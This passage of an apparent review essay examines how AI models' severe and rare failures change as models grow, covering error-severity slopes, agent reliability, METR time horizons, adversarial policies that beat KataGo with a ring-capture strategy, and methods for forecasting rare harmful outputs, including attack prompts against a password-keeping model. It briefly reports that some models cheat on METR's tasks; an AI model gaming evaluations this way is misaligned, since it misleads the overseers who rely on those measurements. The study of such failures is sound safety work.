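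This conclusion depends heavily on how one estimates the slope. Wang's method ignores errors below a cutoff and chooses the cutoff separately for each model. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation becomes +0.84, so larger models have steeper slopes. Wang considers both results real, with one describing the most severe errors and the other describing errors in general.

But the method also tended to choose higher cutoffs for smaller models. It started the fit at severity 3 for five of the six dense models under 10 billion parameters, and at 2.5 or lower for seven of the eight larger ones. Because the scale stops at 4, a fit that starts higher tends to give a steeper slope. The small models' steeper slopes may therefore come partly from their higher cutoffs.

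Wang's main example has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, and they made errors with a severity of 3 or more at almost the same rate, 4,261 per million questions for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. But their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are much more severe.

The table shows results for five dense models on 4,000 of the questions, using the language models' grades.

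| Model (billions of parameters) | Answers with any error | Answers with severity 3 or more | Slope, cutoff chosen for each model | Slope, cutoff of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 45% | 5.3% | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3 (4) | 39% | 6.3% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 63% | 0.9% | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 63% | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Seed-OSS (36) | 57% | 0.6% | 0.57 | 0.78 |

These counts are evidence against Wang's conclusion. Between the smallest and largest Gemma-3 models, severe errors became about ten times rarer, while errors of any kind became more common. But the counts aren't very reliable either. In a pilot with 100 answers, the graders reported severe errors in about five times as many answers as a human expert did. The second grader also failed on many of the small models' answers, which could distort comparisons between model sizes.

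*ERRORQUAKE* gives good evidence that two models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe errors. In a direct comparison of counts, 58 pairs of such models differed significantly. The paper doesn't settle whether severe errors decline more slowly than average error as models grow.

Missing training data is only one possible cause of severe errors. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact and none as fabrications, but they classified 39% of the most severe errors as fabrications. A model may lack a fact because its training data lacked it, but it could still respond "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

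### Consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models as agents on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions.

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the period. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changes and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success better, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

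Consistency improved little, but this doesn't mean that failures shrank slowly. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its tries at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% success scores 0.64 both before and after, even though it fails a ninth as often. The formula may also partly explain the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a model that always fails is perfectly consistent.

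Some of the other measures are closer to a worst error. In the customer-service tasks, recent models broke rules much less often, such as the rule against changing a booking without permission, and severe violations were rare. Harmful failures on this measure therefore fell as accuracy rose. But each model did only 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), so even one that showed no severe violations could have a true rate of about 2%.

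Missing data can't fully explain inconsistent results. An agent that solves a task on three of five identical tries can evidently do it, so the two failures must also involve something that varies between runs. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where they could, but small numerical differences on the servers can still change an answer. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a small early change can alter the outcome.

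Rewording the instructions also caused failures in many models, though the latest models generally did somewhat better. The agents handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding. As with the question variants that Kelly and colleagues tested, a model can respond very differently to two instructions that mean the same to a person.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

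Another way to study rare failures is to require a higher success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, reports how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before an AI agent's predicted chance of success falls to 50% or 80%. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

The 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as "very similar", which implies a similar doubling time for the 80% horizon.

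Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six recent models, using METR's data file. The last column here divides one by the other.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
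| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold, so both improved at about the same pace. The estimates are very uncertain, however. The 95% interval for the last model's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

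For each model, METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/T)^β, where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so a ratio of 6 between the 50% and 80% horizons implies that β is about 0.77. If the ratio stays constant, so does β, and each doubling of T then cuts the odds of failure by about 40% on tasks of every length, including short tasks, where failures are already rare.

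However, both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement. An 80% success rate also still means one failure in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but this is an extrapolation. Extending the curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of only three or four minutes.

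The curve may be least accurate at such lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizon passes through the 2-to-30-minute range later than the 50% horizon, so the two can grow at different rates for a while even if models improve steadily.

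The growth rate seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The newest models are harder to measure because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and because some models cheat. According to Metavert, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

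Results on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the task lengths estimated on METR's scale were 33 times those in OpenAI's figures and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This suggests that performance on real work lags behind performance on benchmarks, but not necessarily that rare failures at work shrink more slowly than average error.

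In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

METR's results don't show why GPT-5 failed. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half its tries at the mixed tasks, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. Those failures could reflect missing data or skills, but they could also come from small mistakes that add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, even if every step is familiar.

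### The worst group of tasks

Testers can also divide tasks into groups and track the group with the highest error. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how unevenly a model performs across tasks, compared with people. In an illustration using a mathematics test and a visual reasoning test, the index fell from 1.50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because visual reasoning, the weaker skill, improved more relative to human scores.

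However, error rates fell by a factor of about 2.4 in both skills, from 12% to 5% in mathematics and from 59% to 25% in visual reasoning. Whether the worst group catches up can therefore depend on how improvement is measured. Two tests are too few to establish a general pattern, and Morris and colleagues use them only as an illustration.

The worst group may also change from one model to the next. In *ERRORQUAKE*, the domains with the most severe errors differed widely between models, with agreement across the eight domains of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A tester who tracks only an older model's worst group could miss the new model's worst group.

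### Problems on which larger models do worse

As language models get larger, their average performance can improve while their performance on some problems gets worse. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Larger models did better on 715 problems. But on 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28 percentage points. Every model, regardless of size, failed on another 9.8% of problems.

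Hakim suspected that writing too much led the larger models away from the right answer. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without instructions to be brief. Those instructions set a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

| Instructions | Small models correct | Large models correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on length | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
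| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The effect varied by benchmark. With brief answers, the large models overtook the small ones on mathematics problems and on science and technology questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap stayed at about 24 points. Hakim suggests that longer answers help there because the model has to combine information from several sentences.

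The experiment probably overstates the effect of brevity. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them and small models well. Some of those results would have been due to chance, so almost any change to the instructions would tend to narrow the gap. A test on problems chosen differently would show how much of the improvement came from brevity. Shorter answers may also be easier for a grading program to read correctly.

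Still, if a change in instructions lets a model solve a problem, missing training data can't be the main reason it failed before. On these 115 problems, errors grew with model size while average error fell. But Hakim selected the problems for this pattern, so they don't show how other rare failures behave.

Progress on whole tasks can also be irregular. Developers often try to predict a larger model's score on a task from its average loss on text, which falls smoothly as models grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance worsened, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

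These results don't show that weak tasks generally lag behind the average. During a sudden jump, for example, performance on a task improves faster than the average loss. Such jumps fit the theory that models learn separate skills one after another, but they could also come from the way a test is scored.

The pattern also changes with the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the models' average losses being too similar. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore look regular with a wider range of models or a better test.

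### Superhuman Go programs with lasting weaknesses

The board game Go is a clearer example of high average strength with a persistent competence gap, because researchers can train an opponent to search for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

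The opponent's most effective strategy is to lead KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The opponent wins this way without playing Go well, and human players can learn the strategy and beat the program without help from a computer.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. They examined a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the weakness, trained another against a series of new attackers, and built a Go program with a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same ring strategy.

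In Go, worst-case performance has clearly lagged behind average strength. Missing data probably contributed, since KataGo learned by playing against itself and such rings of stones seldom arise in normal games. But adding examples of attacks to its training protected KataGo mainly against similar attacks, so the way the network generalises must also be part of the cause.

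## Forecasting where a larger model will still fail

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to search for it. A developer planning a larger language model would rather know about such failures in advance. The developer has three things to forecast, and each requires different information.

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| How large the worst error will be | The dimension of the task space, the smoothness of the target, and how thin the data are at their thinnest |
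| What share of tasks will exceed a tolerance | The density of the data across the space, and the mix of tasks users bring |
| Which tasks those will be | A map of where the sample points lie, or of where the model errs |

Average scores are easier to forecast. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) predicted the benchmark scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from those of much smaller ones. On four benchmarks, including the knowledge tests MMLU and TriviaQA, the predictions were off by about 2 to 3% of the true score. Accuracy is less consistent when forecasts are applied across model families. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to two Llama-2 models and tested it on five others. Many errors were near or below 5 percentage points, but the error for Gemma-2-2B on common-sense questions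 was 26 points.

Even a good forecast of average accuracy leaves the rate of rare failures uncertain. If a developer predicts 98% accuracy and the prediction can be off by up to 2 percentage points, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 4%.

### What clean tests leave open

After m independent random tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on a model's failure share is about 3/m. A model that fails on a share p of tasks passes all m tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/m, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model could therefore still fail on every task in a region that makes up 0.03% of tasks or less.

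*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred. Ruling out a failure rate that low takes about 300 million tests without a failure.

A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data has few examples in the same regions. With a billion training examples and 10,000 test examples, a region needs about 100,000 training examples for us to expect one test example in it. A region with 1,000 training examples has only a 1% chance of appearing in the test set. The test therefore mostly measures the model's performance in regions where it had plenty of training data.

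The 3/m limit also assumes that users bring the same mix of tasks as the test. A tester can guard against a different mix by dividing the tests among regions, but this weakens the limit for each region. If 10,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 regions and all pass, the failure rate in any one region could still be as high as about 3%.

Testing a model on one wording of a question may not show how it will answer when the question is reworded. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

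### Extrapolating from the highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring a probability instead of recording a pass or fail. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a million tries. A query's "elicitation probability" is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If we treat this probability as the error on a task, the highest value among n queries is the worst error, and the share of queries above a threshold is the tail share.

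The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score, fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, and extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. The largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share above a score falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line.

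A straight line on this plot means that −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10^(−8) among 100 queries and 10^(−6) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. That gives 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

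Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of at most 1,000.

- The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they forecast 90,000 queries from 900, this rose to 86%.
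- The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average miss of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.
- The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.
- For the share of queries above a threshold, the average miss was only about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with whole answers, the method predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and it was correct in 75% of cases.

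The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. Each forecast was also for the same model that had been tested. The method can estimate how bad an existing model's worst answer will get as more people use it, but a developer would have to train a larger model before applying the method to it.

### When the tail is not straight

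Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish two assumptions behind the forecast. One is that the tail stays straight out to the rarity of interest, which isn't true of a bell curve or a power law. The other is that the test includes the kinds of task the model will do worst on.

Approximation theory gives examples of both straight and curved tails. If sample points are random and the error is proportional to the distance to the nearest one raised to the power s, then by the tail-share formula the logarithm of the tail share falls in proportion to error^(d/s). The tail is straight only when d equals s. Gans's baseline model has a nearly straight tail, so extrapolation should work well for it. When the dimension d exceeds the smoothness s, the tail falls faster than a straight line and the forecast of the worst error is too high.

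A rare kind of task has the opposite effect, making the forecast too low. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, but a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test therefore usually reflected only the ordinary prompts.

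The same happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, with no trend by model size. In an example they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

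Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the line fits, which cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the error 3.2-fold. Such training could lower a model's score without making it safer, for instance if the model learned to leak the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a trained four-billion-parameter model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. They trained only models of up to eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the remedy works on the largest models.

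### Forecasting location from the data

Predicting which tasks will fail requires a map. The simplest one gives each task's distance to the nearest sample point. A Gaussian process gives a more refined map by using all the sample points at once. It starts from a kernel k, a formula for how strongly the right answers to two tasks vary together. The predicted variance at task x, which is the expected squared error there, is

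σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x),

where the vector k(x) holds the kernel's values between x and each sample point, and the matrix K holds those between the sample points themselves.

The formula doesn't use the right answers, so a developer could calculate the whole map from the training data before training a model. For the same reason, the map can't show where the target is unusually rough. If a tax threshold falls in one of two equally long holes in the data, the map shows the same risk in both. It also misses failures caused by the training method, such as when the small recurrent networks misread boards even where data were plentiful.

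Distance to the nearest sample predicts failures best when the task space has few dimensions. With random data on a line, a task at the 90th percentile of distance is about 22 times as far from its nearest sample as a task at the 10th. In ten dimensions it is only 1.4 times as far, so distance hardly separates the tasks a model will do well from those it will do badly, unless the density varies a lot or the target is very smooth.

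Even a complete map of a small model's errors wouldn't show where a larger model's worst error will be. Suppose a small model in Gans's setting has 1,000 random points, and a larger one keeps them and adds 1,000 more. The small model's longest hole will receive seven or eight of the new points on average, and there is only about a 9% chance that the larger model's longest hole lies inside it.

A shortlist of the small model's 30 longest holes works better. These holes cover about 14% of the tasks, and the larger model's longest hole lies in one of them more than 90% of the time.

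### How fast a user can map a model's errors

Users rarely know where the training data lie, so they have to learn from experience where a model works. Gans treats this as a statistical problem in its own right. The user checks the model on one task at a time, observes its error there with some noise, and assumes that similar tasks have similar errors. The most systematic user always tests the task whose error is most uncertain. After t tests, the largest remaining variance in the user's estimates is at most

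4 × (noise variance) × γ_t / (t − t₀),

where t₀ is the number of tests needed to bring that variance down to the level of the noise. The information gain γ_t is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole map.

How fast γ_t grows depends on the dimension d and on smoothness. For Matérn kernels, a common family with a smoothness parameter ν, it grows roughly as t^(d/(2ν+d)), so the bound on the variance falls as t^(−2ν/(2ν+d)). With ν = 1, halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many tests in one dimension, 4 times as many in two, and 64 times as many in ten. A user with one narrow workflow can therefore learn a model's weak spots much faster than a user who asks it about everything.

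This result guarantees that systematic testing learns at least this fast. Gans calls it a "speed limit", but it doesn't prove that faster learning is impossible. Stone's theorem is better evidence of a limit, because the square root of Gans's bound falls at the same rate as Stone's best possible error for noisy answers, with ν in place of s. Mapping a model's errors is therefore about as hard as learning a target of the same smoothness from noisy examples.

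Real users probably learn more slowly, because they avoid testing a model on tasks where a failure would have serious consequences. Gans shows that if such users only test a model on tasks similar to those they already trust it with, improvements on other tasks don't change how they use it. They could therefore miss that a new model has fixed an old weakness.

### Predicting individual failures of language models

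*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by what it demands instead of by its distance to data. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale. A model with level 2 ability in logic will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however easy the question is otherwise.

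They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. They compared these predictors with one based on word embeddings, which represent a text by the average meaning of its words, and with a fine-tuned Llama model that read the questions. The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over the 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

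| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks already seen | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The embeddings did almost as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but no better than guessing on new benchmarks, where a forecast would be most valuable. This isn't a direct test of how distance from a model's training data affects failure, because the embeddings measure what a question is about rather than that distance. The closest evidence on distance comes from factual questions. *NanoKnow*, for example, found that a model answered almost none of the questions whose answers were missing from its training documents.

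The demand ratings also lost accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on the new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their predictor's own data, which lacked some combinations of demands and had too few very hard questions.

A score of 0.81 is less useful for finding rare failures than it sounds. Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks and the predictor's ratings follow a bell curve among both successes and failures. Checking the 10% of tasks rated riskiest would then catch about half the failures, but the model would have succeeded on about 19 of every 20 tasks checked. The predictor is better at forecasting the share of tasks a model will get right. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new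 benchmarks.

Asking the model itself is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill at a task is comparatively unreliable. On individual questions, though, models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so a user could set aside answers with mid-range probabilities.

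### Holes that close or open as the model changes

The main objection to forecasting where a larger model will fail is that a network doesn't measure the distance between tasks as we do. It converts each task into an internal representation, and two tasks are close for the network if their representations are close. A larger model may arrange the same tasks differently, so a competence gap could close without new data there, or open where the smaller model had none.

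Sato suggests that larger models rely less on memorised products. If so, a hole in multiplication might close as models grow. To answer 127 × 82, a model that memorises needs a training example near it, while one that uses long multiplication can learn from any examples with the same digits and carries. The two models could therefore have quite different holes even with the same training data.

The test itself may also cause some apparent competence gaps. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that more demanding test formats lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters or less training. A larger model could pass such a test simply because it handles the format better.

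Failures can also appear as models improve, as with the problems on which Hakim's larger models did worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports another case, in which language models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster until the pattern changes, as in an epidemic. The most capable models made the worst forecasts of the upper range. The paper attributes this to their detecting the growth more precisely and relying more heavily on it in their forecasts, which helps when the growth continues but does greater harm in the more common cases where it doesn't. A map of the weaker models' errors would have suggested that the most capable models would fail elsewhere.

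Gans's model assumes that scaling "adds coverage rather than reshuffling it", so performance never gets worse on any task. The density of points can also stand for better representations that bring tasks closer together, but only if they bring all tasks closer evenly. Gaussian processes have a similar limitation because their kernel stays fixed. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theories of networks whose features hardly change during training may not explain how networks learn features.

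The objection applies most strongly to forecasts of where a larger model will fail that are made before the model exists. After training, a developer can measure distances again in the new model's representation and use them to choose what to test, though by then it is too late to choose the training data. Another response is to describe tasks in terms that don't depend on any model, as Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings do. These ratings carried over to new benchmarks better than the embeddings did. But each predictor still needs results from the model whose failures it predicts, so a developer would have to extrapolate the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Model size alone wouldn't be enough for this, because Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on size, while reasoning improves greatly when models work through a problem in steps.

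### A forecast from a small model to a larger one

Suppose a small model has trained on a million examples, and its error exceeds the tolerance on 10% of test questions. Its developer plans a larger model with ten million examples. A forecast from the theory of sampling needs all these assumptions:

- Tasks vary in four independent directions, and edges don't matter.
- Examples land evenly and at random, with exact answers, and the larger model keeps all the small model's examples.
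- The target has three bounded derivatives everywhere, and the error at a task is proportional to the cube of its distance to the nearest example.
- Both models represent tasks in the same way.
- The larger model has enough parameters to make full use of the extra data.
- Users bring the same mix of tasks as the test.

Under these assumptions, the average error falls by a factor of 5.6. The worst error falls by a factor of about 5, from roughly five times the tolerance to roughly the tolerance. The share of tasks above the tolerance falls from 10% to 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The small model also failed every task that the larger model still fails.

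The next table shows how the forecast changes under other assumptions that fit the same 10%.

| Assumption | Fall in worst error | Share above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| All of the above | 5-fold | 1 in 10 billion |
| The target's roughness is limited only on average (p = 2) | 1.7-fold | Not determined |
| Each task needs a separate skill, with frequencies proportional to k^(−2) | None until the model learns the rarest skill | 3.2% |
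| The same, with the k^(−1.083) implied by Pythia's loss | None until the model learns the rarest skill | 8.4% |
| The failures are on questions whose input leaves the answer open | None | 10% |

The small model's score alone isn't enough to determine which row applies, but testing a model of intermediate size can narrow the choice. With two million examples, the predicted failure share is 1% in the first row, 7.1% for the k^(−2) skills, 9.5% for the k^(−1.083) skills and 10% for the open questions. A test of 10,000 questions would easily separate 1% and 7.1% from the other figures, but would barely separate 9.5% from 10%.

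The developer can also use the intermediate model to check the predicted locations of failures. If its representation matches the small model's and its training data includes all of the small model's, it should not fail on any question that the small model reliably got right. The developer would have to try each question several times, since a model can fail by chance on a question it usually answers correctly. If new failures persist, the developer can't trust the small model's map to show where the larger model will fail.
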